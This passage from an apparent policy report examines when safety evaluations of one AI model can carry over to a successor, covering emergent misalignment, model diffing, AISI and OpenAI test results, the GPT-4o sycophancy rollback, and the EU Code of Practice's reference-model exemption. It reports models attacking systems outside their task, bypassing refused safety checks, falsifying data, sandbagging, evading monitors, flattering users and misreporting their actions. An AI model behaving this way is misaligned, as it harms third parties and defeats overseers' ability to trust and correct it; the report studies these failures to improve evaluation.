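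Later experiments support this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues artificially strengthened single patterns in four open models. Aligned models then gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting the patterns in misaligned models returned them to nearly normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these patterns, they found stories about villains and domination.

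Others argue that the model infers a harmful intention from the examples, or that it is easier to train a model to be bad in general than bad in one narrow way. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) asks whether the original model already represents the training examples and the test questions in similar ways, in which case the spread would be unsurprising. Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of each account have used different data, models and training methods, so nobody has tested the accounts against one another.

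Reviewers most need to know whether anyone can predict the spread in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. If that holds up, a developer could use the old model to choose which tests to rerun on the new one.

Some of these results may be fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. The researchers then found that most of this effect came from a difference in answer length between the two training sets. Once they matched the lengths, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned. Wang and colleagues had reported that a few hundred harmless examples restore alignment, and this finding deserves the same check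 before a developer relies on it. A repair may also hide the misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt closely resembled the original training data.

### Fine-tuning that looks harmless

Further training can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, which is a simpler problem than emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this happened after small amounts of training, sometimes on entirely benign data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study in which benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.5% in models of the standard design. A plausible reason is that ordinary training examples almost always show a model complying with requests.

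These findings don't contradict the near-zero results in the controls, because a model can remain kind and honest on neutral questions and still become easier to talk into something harmful. So harmless training data doesn't prove that a model still refuses harmful requests. For version 3.1, the company should rerun the refusal tests in full, even if all the programming examples were harmless.

### Tools for measuring similarity

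Researchers have built several tools that measure how alike two models are, and each uses its own sense of "similar".

An equality test checks whether two endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) serve the same model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this as a two-sample problem. The tester sends the same prompts to both endpoints many times, then uses a statistical test to judge whether the two sets of answers differ by more than random variation would explain. The method suits cases in which a provider claims to have changed nothing. Gao and colleagues checked it with a million answers from five models, including versions with compressed weights and versions with a hidden statistical watermark.

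*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of AI models. One reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers that differed statistically from the official model's. The study warns that passing does not certify a reseller, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sent. Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss, as in regression tests.

An equality test would be of little use for comparing version 3.1 with version 3. The company already knows that the weights differ, and with enough samples the test would confirm this without showing whether the difference is dangerous. The test would be more useful after release, to check that the model on sale is the one the safety board approved.

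Model diffing compares what happens inside two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) argues that understanding what changed between models is becoming more valuable than analysing each new model from scratch. People who make carry-over arguments hope for the same thing. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each pattern corresponds to one concept. A crosscoder does this for two models at once, so researchers can see which patterns both models share and which only one has. Wang and colleagues used model diffing to find the toxic persona.

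Such tools partly answer the complaint that nobody can trace what several weeks of post-training changed, because they can suggest where to look. If strengthening a pattern changes the behaviour, as in Vetter's experiments, researchers also have evidence that the pattern affects it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites many studies which found that fine-tuning mostly adjusts mechanisms the model already had, instead of adding new capabilities. This gives developers some support for reusing old capability results, but emergent misalignment may itself be an adjustment of this kind.

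Model diffing raises false alarms and misses some changes. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that a crosscoder can mark a concept as new to the fine-tuned model when the original model also had it but stored it as a combination of other patterns. A change that the dictionary of patterns doesn't capture will not show up. Outsiders usually can't use the method because it needs access to the model's internals. It also would not help anyone judge the terminal, which is not part of the weights.

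Error-overlap measures return to the questions that models get wrong. Two versions that are each 90% right will agree on whether they succeed 82% of the time even if their errors are independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A simple measure corrects for this:

overlap = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The measure equals 1 if the versions fail the same 100 questions out of 1,000, and 0 if their errors are independent. If each version fails 100 questions that the other gets right, agreement is 80% and the measure is −0.11. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) introduces CAPA, a more refined measure that also uses the probabilities each model gives to its answers.

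High overlap supports the claim that version 3.1 behaves like version 3 on the tested questions, and the company can calculate it from results it already has. But high overlap doesn't show that either version is safe. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as models become more capable, which is a problem for any company that uses one model to check another. If version 3 graded version 3.1's answers, high overlap would be a reason to trust the grades less, because version 3 would tend to overlook errors it also makes.

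### How often small changes matter

None of these experiments shows what share of ordinary updates make a model more dangerous. The studies of real updates, such as those by Sheng and Lu or Xu and Wu, measured whether answers to test questions were right or wrong rather than harm. The studies that did measure harm mostly used training data chosen because it causes harm. We can learn as little about the typical update from thirteen datasets that cause misalignment as we can about the typical reused part from four accident reports.

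The controls are the closest thing to a sample of harmless changes, and they mostly did well. Seven of the 12 open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study also never clearly showed the effect of insecure code. A reviewer could fairly conclude that most small changes leave most behaviour unchanged. But the controls are cleaner than real post-training, which mixes many kinds of data and rewards, possibly including some that nobody has checked. A company could better estimate how often small changes are harmless from its own past updates, but only if it had run the same safety tests on all of them.

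## Evaluation results across AI checkpoints and successors

Outsiders can't see how a company's past updates scored on its own safety tests, but they sometimes run the same test on two versions of a model. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available to selected partners. The main test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer checkpoint of the same model, which AISI received later, completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

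### What ten attempts can show

The difference between three successes and six doesn't establish that the newer checkpoint is better at this attack. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the chance that the nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 would be about 0.37 (the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test). Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they claim a difference.

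These results don't show that the two checkpoints are alike, either. A 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −12 to +60 percentage points. A developer could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference" between them, and a safety board might take that to mean the old result still holds, even though the measured success rate doubled.

If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, evaluators would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were equal, they would need about 390 attempts with each to show that the newer checkpoint succeeds at most 10 percentage points more often. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt, so 390 attempts would use up to 39 billion tokens per checkpoint for a single test.

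AISI nevertheless concluded that the newer checkpoint was stronger, and it also had evidence from a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which is about attacking industrial control systems. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and neither the older checkpoint nor any other model had completed it before. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value is about 0.21 for Cooling Tower alone and about 0.07 for both simulations together.

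The best support comes from an index that combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, built by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) places the early checkpoint very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the later one about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months).

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners received the stronger checkpoint on 7 April, so AISI's first figures described a weaker model than the one already in use under the same name. Some commentators argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks they were partly right, but about the weaker checkpoint. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several of the first benchmarks used, so the gap between them appeared only after researchers released harder tests.

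Evaluators often have to test an unfinished model because they need time before the release, and the developer can keep training the model afterward. Presenting a checkpoint's result as a result about the product assumes that the result carries over to the released model, though the people who publish it seldom say so. An evaluator could check this assumption with little extra work by rerunning a small part of its evaluation on the released model, preferably the tests that the checkpoint passed on some attempts and failed on others.

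### How behaviour changes between versions

Skill at hacking is a capability, meaning something a model can do when pushed. A propensity is something a model tends to do unprompted, such as lying about its work or going beyond its instructions. Propensities can change a lot between versions, including closely related ones.

In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, advised against releasing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic attributed the behaviour largely to the snapshot's willingness to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and said that it had mostly trained this out of later versions. If Anthropic's account is right, the snapshot's result would have been a poor description of the final model. A clean result on a snapshot would likewise have been weak grounds for trusting its successor.

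OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives a much fuller comparison of two successive models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table draws on that card. Apollo ran the test with data labels, and OpenAI ran the others.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside its task while working on very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
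| Retried or bypassed an action that a safety check had just refused | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions that it found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Showed in its reasoning that it suspected a test, in the same coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

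The figures for coding tasks are the most useful because they come closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and had each model produce a new final turn with simulated tools. An automated monitor then graded the results, flagging as serious misbehaviour anything that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Sol received 73 of these flags and Astra 34, a split that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times if the models misbehaved at the same rate. Neither model received a flag in the most severe category. By the 3/T rule, the rate of such cases in similar tasks is probably below 1 in 18,000, provided the monitor misses nothing.

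Astra was nevertheless flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. A company that gave an AI agent access to its servers might care more about these flags than about the total.

A second test of whether models stay within their task had a different result. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software outside the exercise, for instance by inventing false identities and making useful contributions to win the developers' trust before offering malicious code. When AISI's instructions forbade internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. AISI also found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out such attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

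So Astra looks much safer than Sol on OpenAI's planted targets and more dangerous on AISI's simulated ones, although both tests measure whether a model will attack something outside its assignment. This may be because OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and the planted targets resemble those tasks more closely. OpenAI warns that its test involved only two planted services. Astra may also have attacked the simulated software because it realised the software was not real. Its reasoning often raised the possibility of a simulation, and AISI says it does not yet know how much that influenced its actions. Even if this explains the attacks, it is a weak defence, since models from other companies have attacked real systems after wrongly judging them to be simulated.

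A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make good results less reliable. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo does not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra either way. OpenAI tried to correct for the problem in the coding tasks by removing every case in which Astra's or Sol's reasoning showed suspicion. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is sensible, but it only catches suspicion that appears in the models' written reasoning.

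OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could underperform on an evaluation without being caught when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, so it shows an ability to hide more than a tendency. Even so, the monitoring depended on a feature of Sol that nobody had promised to preserve, so a company that had relied on it to make Sol acceptable could not reuse its evidence that the monitoring works, even though Astra scores better on most measures of behaviour.

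On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next model in the series, GPT-6.1 Astra, as reported by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, writes Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Mint adds that it relied on outside tools when doing so was unsafe.

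GPT-6.1 Astra was also better at completing complex tasks and less prone to giving up early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a balance between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. The greater persistence could easily be linked to the decline, since a model that learns to persist may treat a refused permission as one more obstacle. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause. The press accounts rest largely on a Wall Street Journal report and give no rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was or whether it would show up in the tests that Astra had passed.

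Anyone who had extrapolated from the improvement between Sol and Astra would have expected GPT-6.1 to behave better still, but OpenAI's own tests found that it had regressed. This is good evidence that minor versions are worth retesting. The company that wants to sell version 3.1 may face a similar problem, because several weeks of practice on programming tasks may have made the model more persistent, and with a terminal it now has ways to act on that persistence.

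### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI missed an earlier regression in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

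OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, for such updates, developers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. This update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

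It would be natural to conclude that OpenAI should have tested the combination, but it did. The combined model went through these checks:

- Automated evaluations of skills and behaviour looked generally good.
- A trial with a small share of users suggested that they liked the new version.
- Safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

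None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. The trial with users could hardly have made up for the missing test, because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up rating that the update had trained the model to earn, and a model that flatters people will get high ratings. The trial was partly a check on whether the training had worked, so it could not count as separate evidence that the result was good for users.

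Only the expert testers gave a warning. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and favourable numbers, chose the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision. Testers must often have vague misgivings about models that turn out fine, and OpenAI doesn't say how many such cases it has had, so the choice may have been less careless than it looks in hindsight. A board that kept records could check how often its testers' misgivings proved justified.

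OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Afterwards it wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. The new tests protect against a repeat of the same failure. For the next behaviour problem that no test covers, quickly restoring the old version is probably the better example to follow, since it limited exposure to a few days. OpenAI could do this only because it still had the old version ready to run.

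### The same weights in a different system

The same model can also score differently under different test setups. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two best scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and handles its notes. The Standard harness carries forward only the visible notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations.

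| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who had studied only the Standard harness would have concluded that low effort makes Astra a weak player, which is false for anyone using OpenAI's features. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

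The same thing had happened with the previous model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. The two settings let the model keep its reasoning and condense the conversation.

ARC Prize reports both figures because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under equal conditions, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. A widely repeated comparison mixed the two, setting Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against Sol's 7.8% under the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this error and admits to having made it too. Under the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% to Sol's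 7.8%, a gap that is still very large but 37 points smaller.

Safety evaluators need the same harness to compare two versions of a model, but the best harness available to estimate the worst a model could do. In its hacking tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results from different years are comparable, and admits that the results therefore understate what models can do. GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

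Access rules can affect evaluation results as much as software does. OpenAI notes that some of its published hacking results for Astra come from a special access programme and do not reflect the default product. Those results are a reasonable guide to the worst case but a poor one to what an ordinary customer's copy will do. OpenAI also says that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, so a reader who compares figures across successive system cards may be looking at three models under two names.

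Adding a terminal to version 3 could in the same way have made its old scores far too low, even with the weights untouched.

### How predictable capability is

Even so, capability has grown fairly regularly across models. AISI rates each of its hacking tasks by the time a human expert would need, using measured times for over a third of the tasks and estimates for the rest. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that does the same for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

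Scores on different tests also tend to rise together. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues collected benchmark results from about a hundred public models and found that a few underlying dimensions accounted for most of the differences between the models' scores. They could then predict how well GPT-4, a strong model at the time, would do on agent tasks from its scores on simpler tests. Those models are now old, but indexes like Epoch AI's depend on the same pattern, because a single number for hacking skill makes sense only if the separate scores mostly move together.

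Progress has not been entirely regular. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 8 months, or grows about 2.8-fold in a year. The later estimate of 4.7 months implies about 5.9-fold growth, so a one-year forecast based on the older estimate would have been too low by a factor of about two. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't tell yet whether this is a faster trend or an isolated jump, partly because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

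A model can also improve at one skill without improving as much at a similar one. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting known software vulnerabilities, but could not conclude the same about finding new ones. Companies using the model reported many more vulnerabilities, but they were also spending much more on looking for them. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data transfer program, tried the model, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

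A steady trend gives a developer little reason to reuse old results, because the trend is upward. If a company releases a new version every five months and keeps pace with the leading models, a doubling time of 4.7 months implies that each version can handle hacking tasks about twice as long as its predecessor could. An update like version 3.1, with a few weeks of extra training, would probably gain less. Even so, it is sensible to start by assuming that a successor is better at any dangerous skill.

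Trends are more useful for checking a new result. If version 3.1 scored well below what its general ability and coding scores predict, the company should suspect a broken test, a poor harness or a model that is deliberately underperforming. A score far above the prediction might mean that the model had seen the test questions in training. OpenAI worried about this when Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI, Astra still did much better than Sol on the new set.

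### Upper bounds from a stronger model

Because capabilities vary regularly across models, one kind of carry-over argument works quite well. If a developer gives its strongest model the best available tools and finds that it can't carry out a particular attack, the developer can argue that a smaller model from the same family, or an earlier checkpoint, can't either. The developer has to show that the tested model is stronger at the relevant skill, that it had at least as good a harness and as many tokens as the weaker model would have, and that nobody has since given the weaker model special training in that skill. If so, the conclusion about the weaker model is about as reliable as the result for the tested one.

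The harness condition is easy to break. Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 isn't an upper bound even for Astra, so it isn't one for weaker models with better software. The bound may also be looser than it looks. If a model fails all ten attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (with 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker who can try ten times would succeed about 95% of the time. So the older Mythos checkpoint's failure to finish Cooling Tower in any attempt was weak evidence that it could not.

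The bound doesn't apply to a stronger successor like version 3.1 unless the developer adds an allowance for expected gains, such as Buhl and colleagues' buffer.

The argument fails for propensity because more capable models sometimes behave better than less capable ones and sometimes worse. In OpenAI's test, Astra never attacked the planted targets, while Sol, a less capable model, attacked them 55.4% of the time. Using Astra's result as an upper bound would have put Sol at 0%. In AISI's simulated software attacks, the more capable model behaved worse, so a bound based on them would have pointed the other way. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable again, and OpenAI judged its behaviour worse than its predecessor's.

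More skill makes a model better able to do harm, so if a model lacks the skill to cause a particular harm, a less skilled model should lack it too. This reasoning doesn't work for propensity, which depends on the situation and on what the developer rewarded in training. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks can lead it to exceed its limits, and penalizing cheating can counter that. One change to Astra's instructions reduced its simulated attacks from 12% of runs to 0.4% without changing its skill.

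Developers don't always need evidence about how a model behaves. If a model can't help with a biological weapon, its willingness to help doesn't matter, and developers can rely on tests showing that a stronger model can't help either. This is the company's best argument for reusing old biology results, if it tested a stronger model than version 3.1. Once a model has the dangerous skill, developers depend most on evidence about its behaviour, which is the least safe kind to reuse from another version. OpenAI says that Astra can find unknown security flaws and attack well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, so its safety in that area has to rest on refusals, restraint, monitoring and limits on access.

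Capability bounds also assume that the model tried its best during testing. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without being detected. If a model did this unprompted, its developer's upper bound would be too low for every weaker model assessed using that bound. Nobody has reported Astra doing this unprompted, but to rule it out, a developer needs to know something about the model's propensities.

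## Reuse of earlier evaluations by AI developers

If a company's strongest model can't carry out an attack, its weaker models probably can't either. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) uses similar reasoning to excuse a developer from some duties when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a company one way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter, which contains these rules, is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

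### Which models can serve as a reference

Developers make the comparison separately for each risk. Samwald and colleagues specify four that every developer must consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people. A model can therefore be the reference for biological weapons without being one for cyberattacks. To qualify for a given risk, it must meet three conditions:

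- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for AI.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models to compare new ones with them. A rival's model can be used for comparison only if the developer has everything it would need to assess that model in full, including the weights. This rules out most comparisons with popular products, such as the argument that a new model is safe because it matches ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks.

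Models sold before July 2025 can be references without a full assessment under the Code, much as American medical devices sold before 1976 could be predicates. In a statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting team's chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. Developers had tested such models under their own policies, but not against the Code's standard, which now applies to other models.

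This exception probably does less harm than the one for old devices, because a new model must not be noticeably more capable than its reference. If the hacking tasks that leading models can complete double in length every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, leading models in October 2026 can complete tasks about nine times as long as those of July 2025 could. A flagship model therefore can't use so old a reference for cyberattacks, but a small, cheap model can. The small model may then avoid outside testing because it is compared with an older model that never had any under the Code.

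### The three tests

A new model counts as similarly safe or safer for a given risk if it passes three tests.

1. **Scenarios.** The developer has looked for ways in which the model could cause the harm, and foresees none that differ materially from those for the reference.
2. **Scores.** On relevant, up-to-date, "light-weight" benchmarks, the model's scores are all equal to or lower than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
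3. **Differences.** The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

The scores test is stricter than it looks if a developer runs many benchmarks. If the new model is exactly as capable as the reference, each of its scores has about an even chance of being no higher than the reference's. If the results are independent, this would happen on all 20 of 20 benchmarks only about once in a million times, so developers need the allowance for error. If they ignore any gain smaller than two standard errors, an equally capable model passes all 20 benchmarks about 63% of the time.

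A developer also has an incentive to run fewer benchmarks. With the same allowance, a model that is truly better by one standard error on every benchmark would pass all of them about 3% of the time if there were 20, and about 60% of the time if there were three. The Code sets no minimum number of benchmarks.

Developers must also allow for uncertainty by adding "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which the Code doesn't quantify. Suppose the reference solves 80 of 200 hacking tasks (40%) and the new model solves 78 (39%). The new model appears to pass, but with 95% confidence its true success rate could be as much as 7 points higher than the reference's. To be 95% sure that it is no better, the developer would need it to score about 32% or less. With 2,000 tasks, about 37% would be enough. Developers who take the safety margin seriously would therefore want large benchmarks, though a company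 that dismissed any difference within the margin of error might prefer small ones. The word "negligible" supports using large benchmarks, because a test with a large error can't show that two models are alike.

An "equal or lower" score is reassuring on a hacking benchmark, but a low score on a test of refusals or honesty is a bad sign. Developers can reasonably apply the scores test only to capabilities, which leaves propensities to the differences test. That test covers only known differences, and a developer who has barely studied how a new model behaves will know of few. This could matter most for loss of control, a risk that depends heavily on propensities. Developers must evaluate every model before release, which limits such ignorance, but this obligation doesn't specify how thoroughly to compare the two models' behaviour.

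### What the developer saves

Under the Code, the developer of a similarly safe model can skip four things:

- hiring independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk;
- giving independent evaluators free access to it after release;
- updating its risk report every six months, if it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified;
- publishing a summary of that report.

The developer still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable, protect the model against misuse and theft, and report serious incidents. The AI Office also receives the risk report, which must justify the choice of reference and the claim of similarity.

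All four exemptions reduce outside scrutiny, so if the comparison is mistaken, the people best placed to notice are no longer involved. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and give a public call of the same length as an example of how to find outside evaluators. Skipping both would save only about two months, or less if the developer already knows whom to hire.

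More companies could want the exemption over time. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to 5–15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models may exceed this threshold within a few years. Many would be far from the frontier and easy to present as no more dangerous than an older model. But the exemption favours established companies, because a newcomer has no older model of its own and lacks enough access to anyone else's to make the comparison.

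If the company with the AI assistant signed the Code and used version 3 as its reference, version 3.1 would probably qualify for some risks but not others.

| Risk | Similarly safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Probably | The extra training was mostly about code, and a rerun of the biology tests is cheap |
| Cyberattacks | No | It has practised programming and can now run commands |
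| Loss of control | No | It can act before anyone reads its output |
| Manipulation | Unclear | Post-training can change how a model treats its users, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o |

For these comparisons, the Code defines a model as a single version, and a change in tools makes a different version. The company could therefore make a separate and better case for a version 3.1 without the terminal.

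The company can't avoid a new assessment by calling version 3.1 the same model as version 3. Under the Code, developers must update a model's risk report when its capabilities, propensities or tools change materially, for example through further post-training or access to additional tools. If the developer made the change on purpose, it must finish the update and a full assessment before selling the changed model. It need not repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". This second route to reuse has no tests like the three for reference models, so the company could keep its old biology results by explaining why they still apply, though it would be sensible to apply those tests anyway.

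### Can a similarly safe model become the next reference?

A model can become a reference once its developer has completed the full assessment. Measure 1.2 of the Code requires that assessment before any model goes on the market. A similarly safe model goes through the same assessment, but without outside evaluators. On this reading, it can be the reference for the next model, and that model for the one after.

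However, when a reference loses its status, developers must complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that a similarly safe model hasn't completed all of it. On this reading, only a model without exemptions, or one sold before July 2025, can be a reference.

The text doesn't say whether the baseline is rolling or fixed. With a rolling baseline, a developer could compare each model with the previous one and disregard a minor gain in capability every time, and no outside evaluator would have to test any model after the first. The developer would still judge each model against its own absolute limits, so the danger is mainly that nobody else would be checking the risk. With a fixed baseline, every comparison would go back to a model that outsiders had tested, unless that model was sold before July 2025 or the developer had searched for qualified evaluators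 and found none.

The stricter reading seems better, because exemptions from outside testing are easier to defend when outsiders have tested the reference model. The chairs wanted the AI Office to add guidance on complying with the Code, and one sentence on this point would be enough.

### When a reference loses its status

If a reference turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on it, or to complete the work it skipped. This clearly improves on the American rules for medical devices, which let a device stay on sale no matter how many of its predecessors companies have recalled.

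But if the company replaces its models every five months, it can withdraw version 3.1 before the six-month deadline without completing the skipped work. The replacement would need a sound reference or outside testing of its own, but customers would have used version 3.1 in the meantime based on a bad comparison. If similarly safe models can be references, a chain of them could take even longer to fix. A developer might argue that it has six months to replace the second model's reference, and that the third model's six months begin only if the second model fails.

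Other parts of the Code require faster action in an emergency. A developer must update its report on a model after a serious incident involving a similar model, and the definition of "similar model" includes reference models. Once the developer judges that the risks are no longer acceptable, it must also act, which can mean withdrawing a model. The six-month period therefore mainly matters when the reference model has become doubtful but nobody has evidence against the models that relied on it. Even then, the developer could ask outsiders to test the most widely used of those models first.

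### The Code against the eight questions

| Question | Does Appendix 2 of the Code require an answer? |
|---|---|
| Was the baseline's acceptance sound? | Yes, except for models sold before July 2025 |
| Would a board accept the baseline today? | Partly, through "no other reasonable grounds" for doubt |
| What changed? | Yes, for known differences |
| Could the change affect this hazard? | Yes, separately for each risk |
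| Is the use the same? | Mostly, through risk scenarios and tools |
| Could the old tests detect the change? | Partly, through up-to-date benchmarks and a safety margin |
| What counts against the comparison? | Partly, through incidents with similar models |
| How far is the baseline from the last full assessment? | Unclear |

The Code handles evidence against the comparison better than the older certification rules do. It requires developers to consider information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, when they look for risks. A company that gives its assistant access to a terminal would have to consider what happened when other assistants got that access. The Code doesn't require the company to find the most damaging case and answer it, but it does bring such cases into the assessment.

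Like the older rules, the Code doesn't require a developer to show that a more dangerous model would have scored higher on the tests. "Up-to-date" benchmarks are more likely to detect a change, but they don't guarantee it. If the reference model already solves 98% of the tasks, a much stronger model can pass with an equal score.

### Anthropic's trigger in 2025

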